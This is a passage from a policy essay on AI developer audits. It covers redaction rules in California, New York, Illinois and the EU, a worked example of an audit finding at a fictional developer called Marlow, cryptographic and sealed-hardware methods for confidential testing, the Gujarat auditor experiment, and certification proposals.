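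The problem of managers arranging their loans to pass does apply to AI. Goldstein and Sapra advise regulators not to give banks the full specification of the test model, just as a tester might keep test questions from an AI developer. Leitner and Williams add that this secrecy can also do harm, since a bank that can't predict the test may avoid investments that would benefit society. Similarly, a developer that knows nothing about a biology test might train its model to refuse harmless questions from medical researchers. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing what the test measures and keeping only the questions secret.

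Goldstein and Sapra also recommend announcing bad news together with a credible plan to fix it, which for banks stops a panic. If an AI developer published such a plan, readers could check later whether it had been carried out, and the developer would find it harder to postpone the repair.

### A frank public review of Microsoft

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's email service. They read mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The homeland security secretary asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, to investigate.

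The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is detailed and blunt. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the digital passes that let people into their accounts. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw also let them use it to open business ones. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul".

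The board published findings that a company would have liked to remove. Microsoft hadn't detected the theft on its own. It learned of the break-in from the State Department, which had paid extra for detailed logs and written its own alert. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. By November it had admitted to the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public statement until 12 March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

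The board protected some sources by writing only "Anonymized" in many footnotes. Other footnotes identify a meeting with Microsoft or a government agency, so readers can see which facts depend on undisclosed sources.

The Cyber Safety Review Board said Microsoft cooperated fully, although the board couldn't compel it to and the company could expect a public report. That is evidence against the view that companies will be candid only in private. But it is one case, and Microsoft had a strong reason to satisfy the American government, an important customer.

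Publication was also easier because Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key nine months earlier and the hackers already knew how they had got in. An AI auditor may find a weakness that no attacker has noticed, and would need to wait for a repair before publishing it. But the board published even though Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, so an unanswered question isn't in itself a reason for secrecy.

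The board had little time to repeat its success before the new Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, as Vasquez (2025) reported in Fortune. According to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025), the board's future was still unsettled that September.

### What the law lets a developer remove

California, New York and the European Union now expect the largest AI developers to publish something about how they manage severe risks, but all three allow omissions. Their rules cover documents that developers write about themselves. They don't cover a private auditor's report to a developer unless the developer uses it in one of those documents.

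| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds for removal | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | Nearly identical | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, where possible | The code requires no explanation of each removal |
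| Who holds the full text | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The developer and the EU's AI Office |
| What a legislature receives | A yearly anonymised report on incidents, and individual reports if officials choose to send them | Yearly reports from a new state office | No routine copy of developers' reports |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies most fully to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They have to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact these documents only on certain grounds, which do not include avoiding embarrassment, and they have to describe "the character and justification of the redaction".

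SB 53's rule on redactions is good, but the check on it is weak. The developer keeps the full text, and the law doesn't require it to show that text to anyone. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but would first need some reason to suspect that a redaction was improper.

SB 53 also creates reports that the public will never see in full. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The California Legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public records law, along with incident and whistleblower reports. Officials may pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries about internal models. From January 2027, legislators will also get a yearly report that combines and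 anonymises information about incidents. They will learn from it roughly how many incidents the office reviewed, but not which companies were involved.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (November 2025) reported that developers were unsure how to protect trade secrets under the law. Martinez (2025), writing in a law review, describes the problem facing a developer that has promised a supplier to keep certain information confidential. If the developer redacts too little, it breaks that contract, but if it redacts too much, it risks a penalty from the state.

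New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers there must also describe and justify their redactions, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that they must report a safety incident to a new office in the state's financial regulator within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. California allows 15 days, unless lives are in immediate danger.

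An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, put stronger limits on secrecy. It let the attorney general read the unredacted safety protocol on request and required developers to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. Legislators later replaced much of the bill with California's wording. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that they also dropped a requirement for outside audits, and that the state regulator may consider further publication requirements.

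The EU relies more on officials to read what companies don't publish. Its AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. A company that signs it sends the Commission's AI Office a full report on each such model. The company publishes only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential.

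Under another chapter, companies keep technical documentation for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request, but the code only recommends making it public, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

In California, the public can read a developer's reason for removing a passage, but may never find anyone independent who has read the passage itself. In Europe, an official has probably read the passage but can't discuss it, and the public may not get an explanation for its removal. A rule combining the two approaches would be easy to draft. The developer would explain each redaction publicly, and an official with the full text would confirm or dispute the explanation.

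### One finding in three versions

Suppose an auditor checks Marlow's claim that no single employee can copy its best model. The full report contains this paragraph:

> On 4 March an infrastructure manager, Ruth Okell, switched off the second approval on the backup service so that a training run could finish on time. From then on, a single engineer could copy the model by marking a restore request as urgent, which made the backup software skip its other checks. Two engineers warned Okell in April. We found no sign that anyone had copied the model, but Marlow had deleted the logs for nine days in March. Marlow restored the second approval on 2 July, after we reported the problem.

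The auditor could publish a redacted version on 10 July:

> On 4 March a manager [name removed] switched off the requirement for a second approval on one of Marlow's systems so that a training run could finish on time. From then on, a single engineer could copy the model [method removed]. Two engineers warned the manager in April. We found no sign that anyone had copied the model, but Marlow had deleted the logs for nine days in March. Marlow restored the requirement on 2 July, after we reported the problem.

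A redaction statement would go with it:

> We have read the full text. Marlow removed a name to protect an employee. It also removed a method, because other companies use the same backup software and its maker has not yet fixed the fault. Neither removal changes our conclusion that Marlow's claim was false from 4 March to 2 July. We will publish the method by 8 October.

Or Marlow could write a summary:

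> An independent audit found Marlow's access controls largely effective. It identified one area for improvement, which Marlow has since addressed.

Marlow's lawyers could probably defend every word of the summary, but it omits that the claim had been false for four months, that a manager had ignored two warnings, and that the missing logs make it impossible to rule out a theft. The redacted version includes all of this and gives an attacker almost no useful information.

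The summary might be illegal in California. SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. To enforce this, the attorney general would need to find out what the full paragraph contained.

The statement is only as reliable as whoever signs it. Apollo Research may explain how redactions affect its conclusions about OpenAI, but an auditor that wants more work from Marlow has a reason to write "neither removal changes our conclusion" too readily. An official or a cleared legislator who had read both versions could also sign the statement.

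The date in the statement matters too, because "when it is safe to do so" could delay publication forever. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if there is no fix. America's audit inspectors give firms 12 months to fix problems in their quality control. An AI auditor could set a different deadline for each kind of material, such as a few weeks for a faulty approval system and longer for a trade secret. A weapons recipe should stay secret, so it would have no publication date. A developer that wanted more time would have to persuade someone outside the company.

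Marlow's own staff were the main threat in this example, so even the redacted version had to wait until the approval step was restored. That shouldn't take long, so little was lost by waiting.

### Fingerprints for secret reports

A regulator who asks for the full report three years after an audit needs to know that nobody has rewritten it. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 offers an easy way to check. It turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint, or to recover a long text from its fingerprint.

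Marlow's auditor could publish the fingerprint on the day it signs the report. The regulator could later run the function on Marlow's copy and compare the result with the published fingerprint. If Marlow had softened even one sentence, the two wouldn't match. SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted text for five years, and a published fingerprint would show whether they had kept the original.

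The auditor needs to add a long random number to the file before computing its fingerprint, and keep the number secret until it reveals the text. Otherwise, if the text were only "pass" or "fail", anyone could compute both fingerprints and see which one matched.

Redacted reports need a slightly more elaborate method, called a Merkle tree. The auditor computes a fingerprint of each paragraph combined with its own random number. It then combines these fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats the process until only one remains, which it publishes. Later it can release paragraph 12 and prove that the paragraph was in the original, without revealing paragraph 13. An ordinary laptop can do this in less than a second.

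A fingerprint shows only that a text hasn't changed. The fingerprint of a careless or dishonest report works just as well.

### Tests in sealed hardware

Sometimes the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret from Marlow, while Marlow wants to prevent the auditor from copying its model. They can still run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer chip. The chip encrypts the contents of this area so that, in principle, even the computer's owner can't read them.

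The two sides first agree on a test program and inspect its code. The chip loads the program and signs a statement containing the program's fingerprint, a step called attestation. Each side checks the statement, then sends in its encrypted secret. The program runs the questions through the model and releases only the scores.

In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The slowdown from using sealed hardware can be small. In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the confidential mode on Nvidia's H100 chips, which were widely used for AI, slowed most typical queries by less than 7%.

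Attestation could also help with a problem the Huawei centre had, which was matching the product in use to the one it had tested. If Marlow's servers ran in sealed hardware, they could report the fingerprint of the model they were running, and an auditor could compare that with the fingerprint of the model the auditor had tested. The fingerprint would also have to cover the instructions and filters around the model.

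The hardware's protection can be broken. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems by placing a home-made device, which cost less than $1,000, between the processor and its memory. An attacker with those keys can forge the chip's signed statements. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has if the test runs in its own data centre, so a neutral site would be safer.

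### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof instead of relying on a chip. This is a mathematical method for convincing someone that you did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers you used. Marlow could publish a fingerprint of its model, run the auditor's questions, and prove that the answers came from the model with that fingerprint, without showing the auditor the model.

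The proofs are short and easy to check but very slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes a question, a test of 1,000 questions would take one machine more than ten days, and longer for the most capable models, which are far larger.

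Proving how a company trained a model is harder still. In 2024, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a training run of 10,000 steps would take more than three months. Researchers have been making these proofs faster, but an auditor who wants to test a large model this year would do better with sealed hardware.

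Even if proofs were easier to produce, they would leave out most of what an audit of a company covers. A proof shows that a particular calculation on particular inputs gave a particular result. Marlow could prove that its best model refused all 1,000 dangerous requests while running another model without safeguards. It could also prove that every request in its backup log had two approvals, but the proof wouldn't reveal that Marlow had deleted nine days of the log. The auditor would have to talk to the two engineers to find out that they had warned their manager in April.

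## Would certified auditors with published opinions be more credible?

An auditor who heard from Marlow's two engineers that their manager had ignored a warning would still have to be willing to report it. Supporters of certification hope that auditors who sign public opinions and can lose their licences would be harder for clients to influence. The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from audits of factories in western India. The auditors were already officially approved, but many of their reports were false until someone other than the factories hired them and checked their work.

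### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, whose report went to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat that changed this arrangement for some of them. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants entered the new system and the rest kept the old one.

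The researchers made four changes for the 233 plants:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent agency went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

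Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For dust and soot, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

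Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups. These firms reported honestly on plants they had been assigned but skewed the figures for plants that had hired them, so the new system didn't work just by finding more honest auditors.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also didn't test publication. The auditors became much more honest even though their reports still went to the regulator and not to the public.

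### What carries over to AI

Suppose similar reforms applied to the Marlow auditor that finds 80% of serious flaws and hides 60% of the ones it finds. Without the reforms, a reader of its clean report should put the chance of a serious flaw at 24%. If the reforms cut the hiding by 80%, so that the auditor hid only 12% of the flaws it found, that chance would fall to about 12%. But if the auditor had such narrow access that it found only 40% of serious flaws, the same reforms would lower the chance only from 29% to 24%.

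Pollution is also easier to check than a company's safety practices. Inspectors can compare a chimney reading with a legal limit, and a second team can measure the same chimney a few weeks later. A second team of AI auditors could rerun tests on a stored copy of a model, but it couldn't repeat an interview with an engineer who had since talked to the company's lawyers. It could still redo a random tenth of the first team's work, and the first team would be more careful if it didn't know which tenth.

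Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. Few auditors are qualified to examine those companies, so random assignment might mean a choice between two or three groups. But the small market also makes the reform more necessary. A pollution auditor who annoyed one plant's owner could look for work at other plants, while an AI auditor who annoys OpenAI may lose much of its potential business.

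The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator, which could punish plants once it started to receive accurate readings. An accurate audit of an AI developer would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

### The AI Assurance Levels

The Gujarat experiment dealt with incentives, while Brundage and colleagues focus more on access. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) sets out what auditors would see, how long they would need, and what they could then claim.

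| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could detect | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without safety filters, and some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | In three weeks of tests, no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
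| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view of models' inner workings, samples of training logs, records of incidents and decisions, and interviews across departments | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its own release rule |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything inside all models, and the right to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | No undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
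| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, several separate audit teams, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

The missing approval step at Marlow shows the difference between the lower levels. An AAL-1 auditor would probably read the rule that every copy of the model needs two approvals and accept the company's word that staff followed it. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the rule with the logs and ask engineers in several departments how they worked. The auditor might still miss the problem if the sample left out the backup service, because auditors at this level assume the parts they examine are typical of the rest.

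Brundage and colleagues call one kind of abstraction error "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many models at once, including internal ones the public never uses, so an auditor who finds the best-known product well controlled may have missed a riskier system.

The proposal sets the same publication rule for every level. Each report would give the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full text. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the unredacted report and could inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before the auditor publishes, so the published findings may be more favorable than the auditor's initial findings.

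They guess, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but that level also calls for records of how the company makes decisions. None of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

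### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first American state to require AI developers to hire an auditor. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which notes that the California and New York laws have no such requirement. Annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

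Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body approves the choice. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

The auditor has a right to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. This is better than contracts that let the developer decide whether to grant each request. But the developer can forbid note-taking and copying, and can make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. An auditor without notes would find it hard to prove later what it had seen.

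The auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report also names the audit team, explains its methods and conflicts of interest, and carries the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The weak point is oversight of the redactions. The developer makes them and has to justify them, but the Act gives the auditor no right to comment on them. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. They can request access to the report, but that access is subject to redactions too. If Marlow blacked out the finding about its manager and called it a cybersecurity matter, no official would automatically see it.

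A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. An AAL-2 audit might cost about as much as the first fine. Most large developers would presumably rather pay for the audit than break the law in public, but the fine alone gives them little reason to buy a thorough one. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### California approves auditors

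On 9 September 2026, California's governor approved two laws about auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which come closest to certified auditors. By 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for their expertise, methods and independence, along with procedures for suspending or removing those that fall short. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the organisations accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Each must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company.

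The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version would have had courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if its model had a certificate when the harm occurred, unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit done to one of the scheme's standards is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. The legislators were right to drop the presumption, because it would have given developers legal protection before anyone knew whether the certificates were any good. Without it, though, developers have less reason to seek a certificate.

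The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026). From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI company needs to comply with state law must first register. Auditors must describe their methods, list any certifications and follow rules on independence. The state doesn't test their competence before registering them, and it must say that registration isn't an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general.

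AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of their work, including any material gaps in their evidence or access. Readers would find this very useful, but the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Legislators also weakened a rule on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version banned an auditor from working for the company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The final version bans individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply for one days after signing a favourable report.

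### Europe's audits of large platforms

*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, compares the Illinois audits with those under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook and TikTok, so it provides some experience of compulsory audits at technology companies.

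Each platform pays for a yearly audit and picks the auditor. The auditor can't have done related consulting for the platform in the previous 12 months and can't audit it for more than ten years in a row. Its opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and if it couldn't examine something, it has to explain why. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the full text and the reasons for each removal. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking the Act.

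The platforms published the first round of reports in late 2024. Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the public learned least about the most disputed matters. The Act also requires auditors to judge, for example, whether a platform has taken reasonable steps to reduce a risk, and auditors relied on definitions and benchmarks from the platforms. An audit of an AI developer against its own safety framework would have the same problem.

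In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. An auditor's published opinion may be most useful when a regulator can also investigate for itself.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check those controls, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems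 get fixed.

The words "or evaluator" make the Accord less strict. They let a company comply by inviting an outside group to test one model, without letting anyone examine how its managers make decisions. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. They will meet regularly to write standards themselves.

None of the quoted commitments requires a company to publish anything. Yet IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a promise that these steps will give the public confidence in the technology. The auditor's report might give the board committee good reason for confidence, but the public would have only the company's word that an audit took place.

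*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the Accord voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the Accord's terms as "police yourselves". That is a little harsh, since the companies agreed to outside checks and acknowledged that governments might later write those checks into law. Still, a company could break its promise to hire an auditor without breaking any law.

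| Scheme | Who approves the auditor? | Who pays? | Standard | What is public? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | The developer | The Act and the developer's own framework | A summary and a redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The assessed company may | Criteria due by 2028 | The criteria, but not necessarily any findings | Loss of the auditor's approval |
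| California AB 1405 | Nobody, though auditors must register | Usually the client | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The register | Removal and referral to the attorney general |
| EU Digital Services Act | Nobody | The platform | The Act and any codes the platform has joined | The audit report, with redactions | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| White House Accord | Nobody | Unspecified, presumably the developer | Left to the companies | Nothing required | None |

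None of these schemes both certifies auditors and requires their opinions to be published. Illinois and the EU require auditors to give opinions and companies to publish them, but neither certifies the auditors. California will approve auditors but will not require developers to use them or publish the auditors' findings. All these schemes let the developer choose its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

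### Standards and staff

Sceptics object that certification is premature because nobody has settled what a good AI audit is. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those standards mostly cover how to gather evidence and stay independent. They don't specify how many failed attempts to break a model's safeguards are enough.

American accountants faced a similar problem. In 1933 and 1934, Congress required audits of companies that sold securities to the public, but the profession didn't adopt a general set of auditing standards until the late 1940s. In 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, didn't exist, including whole warehouses of stock. Its auditors had followed the custom of the time, which didn't require them to inspect the stock. The profession soon made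 stock checks a normal part of an audit.

This history supports starting audits before the standards are complete, because auditors learn what to check partly from their mistakes. Those mistakes are also a reason to treat early opinions with caution. Investors could recover from a fraud at a drugs company, but a mistake about a dangerous AI model might do more lasting damage.

California's agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and rivals have some reason to expose one another's weak practices. But the companies also share an interest in standards they can all easily meet. Under the White House Accord, the companies write the standards alone, so no one involved would have a reason to object to lenient ones.

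There may also be too few auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that Illinois has given the field about a year and a half to build the expertise it needs by 2028. There are few developers, so if six of them each needed ten auditors, sixty people could do the work. But it is hard to find sixty people who understand both the models and auditing methods and don't already work for a developer, since most developers can pay more than a small research group.

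Certification could make the shortage worse by shutting out good testers who dislike paperwork. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants meet several of its requirements by following their own professional rules, so large accountancy firms will find compliance easier than research groups will. Those firms have plenty of people who can examine a company's controls but few who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that one auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in specialists for parts of it. Then an accountancy firm and a group like Apollo could work on the same report, and certification would apply mainly to the firm that signs the report.

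### Who chooses and pays

Certified auditors still have a conflict of interest when the company they examine hires them. Illinois, California and the EU all ban fees that depend on the result, but an auditor can still worry about losing next year's contract. The Gujarat results suggest that such worries can corrupt most of an auditing industry, even when the regulator has approved the auditors.

Illinois already has most of what it would need for a central pool. The Act charges each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering it. Legislators could add the cost of the audits to that charge and let the state assign the auditors. Developers would pay roughly the same total, but an auditor who reported problems wouldn't lose the client. Brundage and colleagues want payment to come from a source other than the developer at AAL-3, but not at the two levels auditors might reach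 soonest.

Developers could reasonably object that a randomly assigned auditor might lack the right skills or also work for a competitor. The state could let a developer reject one name for a stated reason, then draw another. It could also keep an auditor in place for several years to allow time to learn how the company works.

The people who write the rules have interests too. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* names the organisation Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813, and one of the many contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues works there. Other contributors work for companies that could sell audits, certificates or insurance. Their proposals may still be right, and few people without such ties know the subject well. But it would be unwise to let the same organisations write the standards, approve the auditors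 and carry out the audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to supervise auditors, modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects America's audit firms. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Its supervision would supply something like the repeat checks in Gujarat, which neither the Illinois law nor a register provides.

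### Box-ticking and false comfort

The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer did what it said it would do. A developer writes its own safety framework, so it could promise little, keep every promise and receive an excellent report. Facebook's privacy audits had a similar problem, because PwC checked the controls Facebook had described.

The Act does limit this. Frameworks must cover ten subjects, including how the developer protects unreleased models and manages the risks of using them internally. The developer must review its framework every year and publish a justification for any material change. The auditor must also assess whether the senior people responsible for these rules have real authority, which takes more than a checklist. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is good enough. An auditor who thought Marlow's rules were feeble might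 be able to do no more than recommend improvements to how Marlow complied with them.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and judge a company against its industry's best practice as well as its own policies. That reduces box-ticking, but it gives auditors more discretion, which clients can try to influence. A fixed checklist makes it harder for a client to negotiate a failure into a pass. The best arrangement is probably a short list of compulsory checks, such as whether one person acting alone can copy the model, followed by open-ended work that the auditor plans.

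Even a rigorous audit can mislead people who read only the word "certified", because they may assume that someone has checked everything, even if the auditor spent only three weeks on one model. Publishing the level of assurance would help, provided readers learn what the levels mean. The opinion should also give the date, the systems the auditor examined and the requests the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. This would stop a developer from earning a clean opinion by withholding the most important evidence.

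### Ratings from public evidence

Some organisations assess developers without private access. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter limits on advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts grades developers on their published documents, other public evidence and their answers to a survey. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

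An index like this avoids several problems with audits. The developers don't choose or pay the graders, and a company can't stay out by refusing access. Readers can look up much of the evidence and disagree with a grade. They may want to check the grades because the institute has strong views about AI and chooses what counts towards the result.

But the graders can see only what developers publish or choose to tell them. Marlow could earn a high mark for its policy on who may copy its models even if a single engineer could in fact copy the best one. In the earlier arithmetic, the graders hide nothing, but their chance of finding a secret flaw is close to zero, so a good grade is weak evidence that a company is safe. A bad grade can be more informative, because a company that won't describe its precautions either has weak ones or has an unusual reason for hiding strong ones.

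Ratings can also get companies to disclose more. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. The average rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, partly because developers gave the researchers information they hadn't published before. By December 2025, after the researchers revised their questions, the average was only about 40. Public pressure seems to have produced some disclosure, but not a lasting improvement.

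Auditors and graders could use each other's work. An index can show which developers have had an audit, who chose the auditor and what level of assurance the opinion gave. That would make it harder for a company to keep quiet about an audit it didn't like. An auditor can check whether staff actually follow the policies that earned a developer a high grade.

### A certificate for a secret report

Certification can easily be combined with confidential audits, though people sometimes discuss it as an alternative to them. Financial auditors sign a public opinion and keep their working papers private. Illinois will apply a version of this arrangement to AI, with confidentiality rules for the auditor and a redacted report for the public. A certifying body could also require security clearance for auditors who need to read classified material.

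Suppose Illinois had gone further, with auditors drawn by lot from a certified list, paid from a levy, and obliged to send officials the full text. The auditor who examined Marlow's backup service could then have published this opinion:

> In our opinion, Marlow's claim that no single employee could copy its best model was false from 4 March to 2 July. We worked at AAL-2 for four months. The state assigned us to Marlow and paid our fee from the industry levy. Marlow refused one request, for messages between two directors, and we don't know what those messages would have shown. The attorney general holds our full report. A second auditor has repeated a tenth of our work and agrees with our findings.

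Marlow's staff keep their privacy, and a thief learns nothing about the backup software. A reader still can't check the finding, but if the statement were wrong, the attorney general or the second auditor could publicly contradict it.

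## Does the public believe reviews it cannot read?

In the Marlow example, a careful reader used arithmetic to decide how much a clean report should reduce their fears. Most people won't do that, but experiments give some idea of how they judge secret information. Some take secrecy as a sign of quality and others suspect a cover-up, depending on what they see and the reason they hear for the secrecy.

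### Secrecy as a sign of quality

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether Americans think better of foreign policy information when they believe it is secret. A heuristic is a rule of thumb. An article about the research, *how secrecy can distort data* (2013), describes the first two of the three experiments.

In the first, 97 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, played a State Department adviser. They read one good fact and one bad fact about each of four foreign politicians, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the United States should support each campaign. The researchers told some participants that the bad fact was classified and the good one public, and told the others the reverse. The average rating was 2.53 when the bad fact was classified and 3.01 when the good fact was classified.

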